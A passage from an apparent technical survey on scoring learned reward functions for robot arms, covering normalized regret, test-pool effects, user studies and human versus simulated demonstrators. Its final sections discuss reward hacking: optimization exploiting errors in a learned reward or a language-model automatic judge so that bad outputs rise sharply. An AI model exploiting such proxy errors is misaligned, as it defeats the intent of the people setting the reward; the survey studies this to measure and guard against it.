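For the pool, a policy that follows each of the two chosen trajectories with probability ½ has an expected return of 62.5. The best policy always follows the trajectory worth 80, and the random policy averages 50. The expected value difference is 80 − 62.5 = 17.5, and the normalized version is 17.5/30 = 0.58. The same choice that scored 0.78 before thus falls short of the best policy by 58% of the gap between the best and random policies.

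The next table compares all the measures on this pool. The last column shows what happens to the learned reward's result if we add 100 to every return.

| Measure | Calculation | Learned reward | Perfect reward | Random choice | Learned reward, returns + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned reward | average of 65 and 60 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 50 | 162.5 |
| Divided by range, minimum not subtracted | 62.5/80 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 2.03 |
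| Min-max score | (62.5 − 0)/80 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Chance to ceiling | 12.5/22.5 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Relative reward | 62.5/80 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Relative regret | 1 − 62.5/80 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Absolute regret, or EVD | 80 − 62.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Normalized EVD | 17.5/30 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.58 |

Only three of these measures are unchanged both by adding a constant and by multiplying by a constant: the min-max score, chance to ceiling and the normalized expected value difference. Each divides one difference between returns by another.

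Even a perfect reward has some regret in this table, because the table compares an average of two trajectories with the single best one. Hwang and colleagues avoid this when testing their language-guided method on a real robot arm. They take the test trajectory with the highest learned reward and subtract its true return from that of the truly best trajectory, so a perfect reward has zero regret.

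They leave the result in raw units but compare methods by percentage. Compared with a baseline that conditions on language in the ordinary way, average regret was 59.4% lower when the method was given exactly which parts of the state mattered, and 44.8% lower when a language model inferred them. These percentages don't depend on the units, but they also don't show how good the choices are, since a fall from 50 to 20 and a fall from 5 to 2 are both 60%.

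Averaging raw regret over different people's preferences also gives more weight to preferences under which returns vary more. In Hwang and colleagues' simulations, a preference gives each of five features a weight of 1, −1 or 0, with at least one nonzero, so there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. Returns will usually vary more under a preference that involves all five features than under one that involves a single feature, so an average that includes both kinds would unintentionally give more weight to the preferences with many features. Dividing each preference's regret by the range of returns under that preference would prevent this.

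### When the ground truth is unknown

All these measures require the true reward, which a robot in someone's kitchen doesn't have. Trinh and colleagues replace it with a distribution over possible rewards, obtained by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning:

1. Sample many rewards from the distribution, given the demonstrations so far.
2. For each sampled reward, pretend that it is the true one and compute the nEVD of the robot's policy.
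3. Sort the results and find a value that the loss stays below with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
4. If this value is below the person's threshold, stop asking for demonstrations.

The third step has to allow for the limited number of samples. The largest of n independent samples exceeds the true 95th percentile with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so at least 59 samples are needed for 95% confidence that the largest is an upper bound on that percentile. The 99th percentile requires at least 299.

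On a 5 by 5 grid with four features, the bounds were high after one or two demonstrations and close to zero after five or six. The true loss was below the bound in almost every case. The normalized measure works well here because the person can set one threshold without knowing the scale of any sampled reward. But the rewards are sampled from a distribution that relies on a Boltzmann model of the person. If that model is wrong, the samples may all cluster around a wrong reward, and the bound could be low when the true loss is high.

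### One range for the pool or one for each input

In the coffee task, the test pool contains paths between many different pairs of start and goal positions. The top 20 paths may therefore all come from a few pairs where the laptop and the person are far away. A robot, however, is given one start and one goal, and has to choose among the paths that connect them.

Suppose the ten trajectories come from two start-goal pairs. The first has paths worth 55, 55, 60, 65 and 80, and the second has paths worth 0, 40, 45, 50 and 50. The two paths that the learned reward ranks highest, worth 65 and 60, are both from the first pair. The score is therefore 0.78 whether the path it ranks highest in the second pair is worth 50 or 0.

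A good reward can also score badly. For example, a learned reward might rank the paths within each pair perfectly but add 100 to every path in the second pair. Potential shaping can do this, because the amount it adds depends on where a trajectory starts and ends. The robot would still make the best choice in every task, but the top two paths in the pool would be the ones worth 50 each, and the score would be 0.63, the same as chance. This mainly affects neural network rewards, since a weighted sum of four features can rarely express such a shift.

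Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, use a measure that treats each input separately. They study rules for decisions such as who should receive a kidney, learned by asking a person to compare two candidates at a time. An input is a set of five candidates. The regret at an input is the true value of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the learned rule selects, and the range at an input is the best value minus the worst. They then define

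average regret = (mean regret over inputs) / (mean range over inputs)

worst-case regret = (largest regret at any input) / (largest range at any input)

For the two start-goal pairs, suppose the learned reward leads to the path worth 65 in the first pair and a path worth 50 in the second. The regrets are 15 and 0, and the ranges are 25 and 50. Average regret is 7.5/37.5 = 0.20, and worst-case regret is 15/50 = 0.30. If the learned reward instead leads to the path worth 0 in the second pair, average regret rises to 32.5/37.5 = 0.87 and worst-case regret to 1.

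Flanigan and Si's definition divides one mean by another instead of averaging each input's own fraction, so inputs with a wider range of rewards have more influence. If all five paths for some pair were worth between 50 and 50.1, choosing the worst would lose 100% of the range at that input but only 0.1 in reward, so that input would barely affect the score.

Their worst-case measure is less intuitive, because the largest regret and the largest range can come from different pairs. In the first case above, it divides the regret of 15 from the first pair by the range of 50 from the second, giving 30%, although 15 is 60% of the first pair's own range. The measure compares the largest loss with the largest possible loss, which is reasonable if one mainly wants to avoid large losses.

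Average and worst-case regret can differ greatly. Flanigan and Si simulated people who sometimes found two candidates too hard to compare but had to answer anyway. The learner assumed that they answered in the standard way. The table shows the results for three ways the simulated people settled these comparisons, averaged over 40 randomly drawn sets of true weights.

| How the person settles a hard comparison | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
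|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important feature that favors one side clearly | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favors the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

All three learned rules look close to perfect by average regret, but none does by worst-case regret, which also reverses the ranking of the first two. Flanigan and Si attribute this to the kind of error in the weights. Deciding by the most important feature exaggerates weights that are already large, so the resulting mistakes still tend to favor something the person values. Coin flips produce errors in no particular direction, and some input can be found that reveals them.

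The average came from 300 randomly sampled inputs, and linear programming gave the exact worst case over all possible inputs. This works because the rule is linear and each candidate is five numbers between 0 and 1. For a robot arm, a researcher could report the largest regret among the start-goal pairs in the test pool, but pairs outside the pool could have higher regret.

### Choosing, planning and training

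In the tests so far, the learned reward has mostly been used to choose from a list. It can also be used to guide a planner or train a policy, and the same reward may get quite different scores across these three uses.

Choosing trajectories from a pool takes the least computation. The software calculates 10,000 weighted sums and sorts them, and doesn't need a search that could fail. Regret can't be negative because the chosen trajectories and the best one come from the same pool. The disadvantage is that the pool limits which mistakes the learned reward can cause. If no trajectory in the pool spills the coffee, none that does can be chosen, even if the learned reward favors spilling.

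With planning, an algorithm searches for the trajectory with the highest learned return for a given start and goal. This is much closer to what the robot will do, and it is the setting in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's definitions. Each score applies to only one planning problem. When they moved the goal in the path example, the weights that had lost 0.52 points led to a path as good as the user's best. The score also depends on the planner, which must find the best trajectory under the true reward too. If that search stops at a mediocre path, the learned reward will look better than it is, and its regret may even be negative.

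A robot that must react to events needs a trained policy, which is scored by its expected return over many runs. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's regret from a starting state as the best achievable expected return from that state minus the policy's own, and then average over starting states. They look for a policy whose average regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given what can be inferred about the reward from the demonstrations.

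They break this regret down into single decisions. The *immediate regret* in a state is what the policy loses by taking its action there and acting perfectly afterward. The total regret is the discounted sum of these losses along the way. If every one of them is below ε(1 − γ), the total is below

ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 10, for example, each decision may lose up to 1 point. This per-decision limit is useful because it shows where the policy needs more demonstrations, which a single overall score can't show. But ε is in raw reward units, so choosing it requires a scale like the one Trinh and colleagues' normalization provides.

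Bajgar and colleagues work with a finite number of states and actions, where software can find the best policy for a given reward. On a robot, training may fail even with a perfect reward. A fair comparison therefore also needs a policy trained on the true reward, with the same algorithm and amount of training. In the experiment with the disabled ant, for example, the healthy expert scored 1,538, the policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and AIRL scored 130. Most of the gap between AIRL and the expert was therefore not caused by the learned reward.

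### What a paper needs to state

To interpret a normalized score, a reader needs to know the ground-truth reward, including how the researchers scaled its features. If four features each have a weight of 1, a one-unit change in any of them changes the reward by the same amount, so their relative importance depends on the units. If one paper measures a cup's height in meters and another measures it in centimeters, the same weight makes height a hundred times as important in the second.

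The reader also needs to know how the researchers generated the pool, how large it is, and whether they held out whole start-goal pairs or individual paths. If paths from the same pair appear in both training and testing, the test is weaker evidence of how the learned reward performs in new situations. The paper should also give k, the rule for ties and the exact formula. Merker and colleagues state the pool's size, how they generated it, k and the ground-truth weights in the user study, which is enough to understand their method in outline. They don't state whether they subtract the minimum, and they don't give the scores for random choice or the true reward.

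The error bars in the simulations show standard errors over five random seeds. In the user study, the researchers repeated each fit 100 times, because fitting is partly random, and used the median result. The median is a fair summary of a typical fit, but a robot in use would get only one fit, and the median doesn't show how bad an unlucky one would be.

A paper could supply most of the missing information in one line by reporting the lowest, average and highest true returns in the pool, and the average of the k highest. Readers could then convert its score into any of the measures in the table for the pool of ten. The researchers already have these numbers, since they need the true return of every trajectory in the pool to find its range.

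## Experiments with human demonstrators

In their user study, Merker and colleagues use this score to test whether rewards learned from people go wrong because it's hard to attend to all four objectives at once while guiding a robot arm. The demonstrations may then contain little information about one of the objectives.

### Neglect looks like indifference

To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

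P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how reliably their demonstrations reflect that. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. So someone who cares about the laptop but pays it no attention (θ = 1, β = 0) produces the same paths as someone who pays full attention but doesn't care about it (θ = 0, β = 1).

With a single β, this ambiguity affected only the overall size of the weights, but here it also affects their ratios, which determine the path the arm takes. Ordinary MaxEnt IRL assumes a single β, so it treats a demonstrator's neglect of the laptop as indifference to it and gives the laptop a weight near zero. More demonstrations of the same kind bring the estimate closer to zero.

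### Finding the neglected feature

The method relies on people being consistent about what they attend to. If someone is watching the laptop, their distance from it should vary little between demonstrations. The software therefore computes each feature's variance across the demonstrations and compares it with the variances expected with and without attention.

To find those expected variances, the researchers simulated a demonstrator for every subset of the features, with β = 80 for the features in the subset and β = 0 for the rest. They generated 20 demonstrations for each, repeatedly drew ten of them, and fitted chi-squared distributions to the resulting variances. The software picks which of the 16 subsets of the four features was most probably neglected.

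As an invented example, suppose the laptop feature has an average variance of 1 with attention and 4 without. If the variance across ten demonstrations is 3, the chi-squared formula makes neglect about 49 times as likely as attention. If the variance is 1.5, attention is about three times as likely as neglect.

High variance in a feature can mean that the demonstrator neglected it or didn't care about it, so a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about. The paper notes that a feature can also go untaught because it barely changes during training, for example if the laptop is always at the far edge of the table. This problem is harder to fix, because such a feature would have low variance and the method would tend to classify it as well taught.

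### Asking about it, and weighting the answers

The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. The software fits one set of reward weights to all the demonstrations, but uses different values of β for the original and added ones. For the original demonstrations, β is low for the neglected feature and high for the others. For the added demonstrations, the reverse is true. Each group has its own partition function, because changing β changes the model's probabilities.

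The gradient shows what this does. A group of n demonstrations contributes the following to the gradient for θᵢ, apart from a constant factor:

n × βᵢ × (demonstrated average of feature i − expected average)

If βᵢ is zero, the group has no influence on θᵢ. The first demonstrations then no longer pull the laptop's weight toward zero, and the added ones no longer affect the weights of features the person was told to ignore. The problem remains convex because the software fixes every β before fitting θ.

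Suppose every path passes either near the laptop (feature value 0) or far from it (feature value 1). The person passes far from it in five of the first ten demonstrations and in four of five added ones. With β = 2 for all 15 demonstrations, the laptop's weight is ln(0.6/0.4)/2 ≈ 0.20. Setting β to zero for the first ten and keeping it at 2 for the other five gives a weight of ln(0.8/0.2)/2 ≈ 0.69.

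Someone asked to focus on a laptop may steer clear of it just to be helpful, even if they don't care about it. Without that effect, we might expect them to pass far from it only about half the time, which would give a weight near zero. The product βθ also remains a problem, because if being asked makes a person twice as careful as assumed in the software, the fitted weight is twice as large as it should be.

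### The simulated tests

In the simulated coffee task, the researchers made the simulated person ignore one or two features in the ten initial demonstrations. In each added demonstration, the person attended only to the features the robot asked about.

The researchers compared the method with two versions that ask about randomly chosen features. One chooses again for each added demonstration, and the other chooses only once. The method outperformed both for each of the four features and for all six pairs, although its advantage varied between pairs. It performed almost as well as the version that always asks about the neglected features. It also did well when the researchers added four irrelevant objects to the list, because the language model removed them.

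Random questions are a fairly weak baseline. When one of four features is neglected, the version that chooses a feature only once picks the wrong one to ask about three times out of four.

Table height was unusual because the score was already high before any correction. Attending to the other three features tended to produce paths that also did well on height. Neglecting a feature therefore doesn't always lower the score, so a high score doesn't show that the learner has found that feature's weight.

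The simulated person also behaves exactly as the fitted model assumes. Merker and colleagues call their simulation conservative because a real person would probably pay some attention to the other features and so provide more information. That is reasonable, but the simulation omits the possibility that a real person misunderstands the question.

### Twelve people and a real arm

The user study had 12 participants with moderate experience of robots. Each taught a real arm under three conditions, with two participants for each of the six possible orders:

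- **Unguided:** the robot asked for demonstrations without saying why.
- **Rollout:** the robot first carried out a path chosen by its current reward, so that the participant could see what was wrong.
- **Explanation:** the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

After practicing, the 12 participants each gave three demonstrations per task in all three conditions, for a total of 216. Each condition had two tasks, one about distance from people and one about distance from the laptop. The researchers reminded participants of all four objectives before each condition and scored the results with the equal-weight ground-truth reward.

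The software combined each participant's demonstrations with a fixed initial set, and the explanation always named the right feature. The study therefore tests the question and the weighting, but not whether variance reveals what real people neglect. The study also can't show whether the method can detect real indifference, because the researchers told participants that all four objectives mattered.

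The next table shows the average change in the normalized score, along with participants' survey answers. The workload figure comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which lower scores are better.

| Condition | Change in score | Tasks in which participants reported emphasizing the neglected feature | Workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 20 of 24 | 28.1 | 2 |
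| Rollout | −0.016 | 15 of 24 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 23 of 24 | 25.6 | 5 |

The score differences between conditions are statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < .001) but small. A gain of 0.021 is about 2% of the range of returns in the test pool. Each average has a standard error of 0.005.

Watching the robot didn't help participants focus on the neglected feature. In nine of the 24 rollout tasks, they reported emphasizing only other features, compared with four when they had no guidance. A single path can look bad in several ways without showing which feature the robot has learned incorrectly.

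Neither the differences in workload (p = .48) nor the preferences (p = .62) were significant. Merker and colleagues had expected explanations to reduce effort, but participants still had to push the same arm along similar paths the same number of times. One participant who preferred the rollout liked being able to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", while another preferred being told exactly what the robot was unsure of.

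### Did the explanation help, or the weighting?

The main comparison changes two things at once. The explanation condition used the separate β values, while the other two used ordinary MaxEnt IRL. The researchers therefore also fitted the explanation demonstrations without the weighting, and the average change fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. (Their test treats a person's two tasks as independent, but the difference would still be significant at the 1% level if the two were perfectly correlated.)

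When the weighting was applied in every condition, explanations still did best on average, but the conditions no longer differed significantly (all p ≥ .183). So most of the measured gain came from the weighting, and the study doesn't show that explanations produced better demonstrations for learning the reward. It had only 12 participants, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit either.

Merker and colleagues argue that only an explanation justifies the weighting, because otherwise the robot doesn't know what the person was attending to. This argument is a good one when applied to the added demonstrations. But the weighting also reduces the influence of the *initial* demonstrations on the neglected feature, and a robot that has detected the neglect can make that reduction without an explanation. A useful test would lower β for the neglected feature in the initial set under every condition,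 and use the special values for the added set only after an explanation.

The survey answers suggest why the weighting might work without an explanation. In 20 of the 24 unguided tasks, participants reported emphasizing the neglected feature anyway, along with others, so the assumption that they were attending to it was often partly right.

### What "uncertain about the laptop" means

The explanations changed what people demonstrated. In the task about distance from people, the spread between participants in distance from the laptop was 3.36 times as large with the explanations as without guidance, and the spread in how upright they held the cup was 1.85 times as large. This fits the instruction to focus on one thing and relax about the rest.

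The spread also increased for the feature the robot named. Its standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with it in the task about people, and from 0.062 to 0.137 in the task about the laptop. The averages barely changed, with the laptop feature going from 0.378 to 0.380.

Merker and colleagues trace this to two reasonable readings of the request. If a robot is uncertain about its distance from the laptop, one person may demonstrate a safe working distance, which can mean moving closer than before. Another may keep the arm as far away as possible. The ground-truth reward always increases with distance, so the first demonstration scores worse, even though that person may have understood the task. They suggest showing the intended behavior alongside the feature's name. That should reduce the confusion, but the robot then needs more information about the answer before it requests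 a demonstration.

### Choosing between two paths

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same three researchers replace the added demonstrations with choices between two simulated paths. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and selects pairs of paths whose comparison should be most informative.

The experiment had 12 participants, with ten questions per task. Discarding the misleading estimates and naming the neglected feature each raised the score significantly, and doing both raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The benefit can't be credited to clearer answers alone because, as in the first study, an explanation also changes the model, which then assumes that the person ignores every other feature.

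This time, explanations did reduce workload (p = .002). Choosing also took much less physical effort than guiding the arm (rated 3.8 against 31.7), although the 31.7 comes from participants in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not significant.

Focusing on one feature can also make it harder to learn the tradeoffs between features. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but the score later declined. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how to trade off extra distance against a slightly tilted cup. One participant similarly wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

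### When the person names the feature

In Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, the person tells the robot which features matter. If the person says to stay away from the laptop, the robot can infer that they don't care about the other features. But if the person then neglects the laptop in the demonstrations, passing it at random distances, the learned reward will still give it little weight.

For the test on a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 assigned preferences, two per preference in each of 12 arrangements of the objects. The 59.4% and 44.8% reductions in regret mentioned earlier are for preferences that the reward hadn't been trained on. Regret was therefore about 36% higher when a language model judged what matters than when this was known exactly (55.2 against 40.6, with the baseline at 100).

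Vague instructions are harder. When the instruction was only "Stay away", a language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. In simulation, it recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time on six single-feature preferences.

This study covers many more preferences than the coffee study, but only two people's habits. Experts who have guided an arm hundreds of times are also probably more consistent than someone trying it for the first time, so the result may not carry over to ordinary users.

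### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they had demonstrations from both a person and a trained agent, and the best choices depended on which they used. AIRL's reward worked best with the agent's demonstrations, and GAIL's with the person's. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states usually improved performance with agents' demonstrations but reduced it with the person's.

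Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people sometimes pause to think, so the most common action in a state may be to do nothing. The person could also stop whenever the task seemed finished, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. That difference comes from the experimental setup, so it may not matter elsewhere. They conclude that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, but acknowledge that two tasks are too few for general conclusions.

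More recent evidence also shows large differences, but not always in the same direction. In a lunar lander game, *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) found that the standard imitation methods it tested appeared unable to learn from human demonstrations, though its own method could. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) found human demonstrations far more useful than those from an automated program. They trained a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, using 50 successful demonstrations for each of 29 tasks. The model succeeded 97.7% of the time after learning from people and 56.7% after learning from the program.

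The program's movements were jerkier than people's, so Kingetsu and colleagues limited its speed and rotation to human levels. This removed about two-thirds of the difference in jerkiness. But on the ten tasks they used for this test, success rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, compared with 97.8% for human demonstrations. Synthetic demonstrations can evidently look much more human on simple measures without becoming much better for teaching. (Further practice with reinforcement learning brought the average over all 29 tasks to 96.0%.)

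However, a ranking of methods found in simulation can also hold for people. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, first tested their method on synthetic demonstrations with random errors added to the actions, then on data from 20 people. It generally outperformed the alternatives in both settings.

These papers all study imitation of behavior, and only Orsini and colleagues' methods are closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. A more specific reason for caution with MaxEnt IRL is that the simulated demonstrator usually follows the same exponential model that the software fits. The simulation can therefore test whether the fitting works, but not whether people behave that way.

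Unlike a real person, a simulated one has a known reward. In *MEREQ*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) use MaxEnt IRL to adjust an existing policy. When a simulated expert corrected a robot pushing a bottle, they could compare true returns, which averaged −140.5 for their method and −115.9 for the expert. With a real person, they had no access to the reward, so they measured how often the person intervened instead.

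## Where the normalized score misleads

The normalized score depends on more than the quality of the learned reward. In the procedure that Merker and colleagues describe, the pool sets the scale, only 20 trajectories count, the pool mixes different tasks, and shaping can change the ranking. These effects are inferences from the arithmetic of the procedure. The researchers didn't measure them, and some may be small in the coffee task. Other studies provide experimental evidence about the effects of new tasks and stronger optimization.

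### The pool sets the scale

Deleting the trajectory worth 0 from the pool of ten lowers the score of the same two choices from 0.78 to 0.56. Adding a terrible trajectory raises it. If the path generator also produces a trajectory worth −320, the range becomes 400 and the same two choices score (62.5 + 320)/400 = 0.96. Random choice then scores 0.84, higher than the learned reward did in the original pool.

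Measuring from chance to the ceiling doesn't fully solve this. On that scale, the learned reward scores 0.56 in the original pool, 0.41 without the trajectory worth 0, and 0.82 with the disaster added. The disaster lowers the average for random choice, so the learned reward scores higher for avoiding a trajectory that almost any reward would avoid.

In the coffee task, the worst path in the pool depends on how strongly the software perturbs the shortest paths. A score of 0.85 in one paper and 0.80 in another is therefore weak evidence that the first method is better. Comparing methods on a single pool is much safer, because a change in the lowest or highest return rescales every method's score in the same way without changing their order. But it can change how large a difference looks. Choosing trajectories worth 72.5 on average instead of 62.5 adds 0.125 to the score in the original pool,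 but only 0.025 in the pool with the disaster. The gain of 0.021 in the coffee user study could be a large or small share of what was achievable.

### Only 20 trajectories count

The order of the 9,980 trajectories that aren't chosen doesn't affect the score. Merker and colleagues generated ten paths for each start-goal pair, so the test pool covers at least 1,000 pairs, and the chosen paths come from at most 2% of them. In principle, a learned reward could rank the worst path highest for all the remaining pairs and still get the same score.

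Four weights that find 20 excellent paths among 10,000 can still be badly wrong about one feature. They are probably sensible overall, because a reward that applies the same four weights everywhere can't be very erratic.

As an illustration, suppose the totals of the four features vary independently, by the same amount, and follow normal distributions. The true reward weights them equally, and the learned reward gets three of the weights right:

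| Learned weight on the laptop feature | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.79 |
| Random choice of trajectories | 0.50 |

A reward that gives the laptop zero weight scores nearly as well as the true reward, and even one that favors paths near the laptop scores far better than chance. In both cases, the top 20 paths do well enough on the other three features to keep their average return high. Raising the laptop's weight from 0 to 0.2 adds about 0.02 to the score, roughly the gain from explanations in the user study, so a small gain in score can reflect a useful correction to a weight. In the real task, the features are probably correlated, so the numbers will differ.

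### Credit for choosing an easy task

Because the pool mixes many start-goal pairs, a learned reward can score well by picking paths from easy pairs. In the two pairs described earlier, the paths are worth 55, 55, 60, 65 and 80 in one and 0, 40, 45, 50 and 50 in the other. Suppose a reward recognizes the easier pair but ranks the paths within each pair at random. Its two choices average 63, for a score of 0.79. This is slightly higher than the original learned reward's 0.78, but the random ranking can't help a robot choose a path when its start and goal are already fixed.

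A linear reward uses the same weights to compare pairs and to rank paths within a pair. It can rate an easy pair highly only by weighting the features that make it easy, such as a large distance from the laptop. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence of good rankings within pairs if the same features vary between pairs and within them. But if laptop distance depends mostly on the start and goal, while tilt depends mostly on the perturbation, a reward with a good laptop weight and a useless tilt weight will score well and still rank the paths within a pair badly.

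### Shaping can change the score

Potential shaping can lower a learned reward's score to chance, as in the earlier example, without changing which path the robot picks for any start and goal. Shaping the ground-truth reward can also lower the score without changing which behavior the experimenter considers correct. Suppose the experimenter's reward gives every path in the second pair an extra 100. It still favors the same path in each pair, but the true returns now run from 55 to 150. The original choices, worth 65 and 60, now score (62.5 − 55)/95 = 0.08, down from 0.78 and far below the 0.47 for random choice.

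The risk is greater for AIRL than for a reward with four weights on state features, because ranking a pool that mixes start-goal pairs by AIRL's full function f would make the score depend partly on the shaping term h. Scoring each start-goal pair separately would remove both the effect of shaping and the credit for easy tasks.

### A good estimate can become a bad one

Even a fair score on one task may not carry over to another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora show this with the earlier path example, in which the user cares equally about how short and how smooth the path is. They compare two estimates of the user's weights that are wrong by the same amount. The table gives the user's own return for the path each set of weights produces.

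| Weights | First goal | Loss | Second goal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (0.5, 0.5) | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Estimate A (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

Estimate A is better for the first goal, but for the second goal, B leads to the user's best path and A doesn't. (The paper prints B's relative reward for the second goal as 0.1, but the returns imply 1.) A researcher who tested only one goal could therefore pick the wrong estimate for the other.

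Small changes in the weights often leave the best path unchanged, but a slightly larger change can make the planner switch to a very different one. For example, the robot may pass an obstacle on the same side under many different weights, and take the other side only when the weight on path length is high. Where these switches occur depends on the layout, so the same error in the weights can have no effect on the score in one room and lower it substantially in another.

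Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that however high the relative reward is in training, there are test tasks for which no lower bound above zero holds. This can happen if one feature can be positive while another is negative. Suppose a new task offers a path with features (1, 1) and another with (6, −6). Estimate B gives them returns of 1 and 1.2, so the robot takes the second path, which is worth 0 to the user, while the first is worth 1. If both features are costs, as in the path example, the path selected by estimate B never costs the user more than 1.5 times as much as the best one.

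To see how common the problem is, they ran simulations in three settings: a version of the path task that also included closeness to people; a driving simulator with four features, such as keeping to a lane; and a robot arm serving drinks, with eight features and trajectories recorded on a real system. They drew 100 random weight vectors, treated each as a possible estimate of a user's weights, and correlated the relative rewards in a training task with those in test tasks.

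| Setting | Mean correlation | Lowest and highest | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 0.44 | −0.50 to 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.48 | −0.57 to 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Serving drinks | 0.80 | −0.21 to 1.00 | 0.80 |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that the reward in training is not a reliable indicator for path planning and driving. This seems right for path planning, but a little harsh for driving. The rank correlation of 0.76 means that the better estimate in one driving task was usually the better one in another, which is what matters when comparing methods. In some driving tasks, nearly every weight vector led to almost optimal behavior, so there was little to predict. The estimates were also random rather than learned, and errors from a learning algorithm might transfer better or worse.

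They recommend testing on several tasks, possibly chosen to be difficult. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further by measuring a reward's worst loss over a whole set of environments with different dynamics. They also choose where to collect demonstrations:

1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until the estimated reward is accurate enough to guide the next choice.
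2. For each environment, calculate how much its best policy depends on parts of the reward that the demonstrations have left uncertain.
3. Ask for the next demonstrations in the environment where this is greatest, update the estimate, and repeat.

After n rounds, the worst loss is at most proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The method assumes a linear reward and a demonstrator who follows the exponential model with a known amount of noise. If the demonstrator falls short of that model, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the shortfall. For an environment outside the set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations there are.

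### A harder search finds worse mistakes

Choosing from a pool of slightly perturbed shortest paths is a weak form of optimization. A planner or a newly trained policy can find paths the generator would almost never produce. Suppose one generated path in a million exploits an error in the learned reward, for example by holding the cup at a strange angle that gets a high value. A pool of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing such a path, so the learned reward will probably get an excellent score, but a good planner may well find the path on its first attempt.

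*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple version of this problem for language models, where developers often replace expensive human judgments with a cheap automatic judge. Good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives the bad ones a positive reward. If that reward is 0.5 and the original model produces a bad output once in 1,000 tries (both numbers are invented), the judge's mean squared error on the original model's outputs is only 0.001 × 1.5² ≈ 0.002.

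In one analysis, optimization multiplies the probability of each output by exp(b × reward) and rescales, where b is the strength of the optimization. The share of bad outputs rises from 0.1% to 13% at b = 10 and to 96% at b = 20. The judge's average error on the original outputs is the same for every b, so measuring it more precisely would not have revealed this increase.

They also prove a general bound:

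regret ≤ (b/2) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's error

Regret here includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The coverage factor is large if optimization can make an output much more common than it was among the outputs people checked. A small error on those outputs therefore gives a useful guarantee only if they resemble the outputs optimization will produce.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that no learning algorithm can avoid this problem in the worst case, which the upper bound alone doesn't establish. For every learner, some possible true reward forces a regret of order √(Cε), where ε measures the error that remains even in the best available reward model and C measures how poor the coverage may be. This term doesn't shrink with more data, although another term in the regret does.

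*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same idea to define *reward hacking*, which occurs when a substitute reward correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but optimizing the substitute earns less true reward than the base policy does. In one example, average speed tracks commute times well in ordinary human traffic, but a policy that maximizes average speed does worse than typical human driving. In the coffee task, the path generator acts as the base policy. A high score shows that the learned reward picks out good paths among those the generator makes, but a stronger search could still lead to reward hacking.

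### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same pattern in three simulated robot tasks. They trained neural network rewards on about 52,000 comparisons between trajectories, labeled using a known true reward. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

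| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

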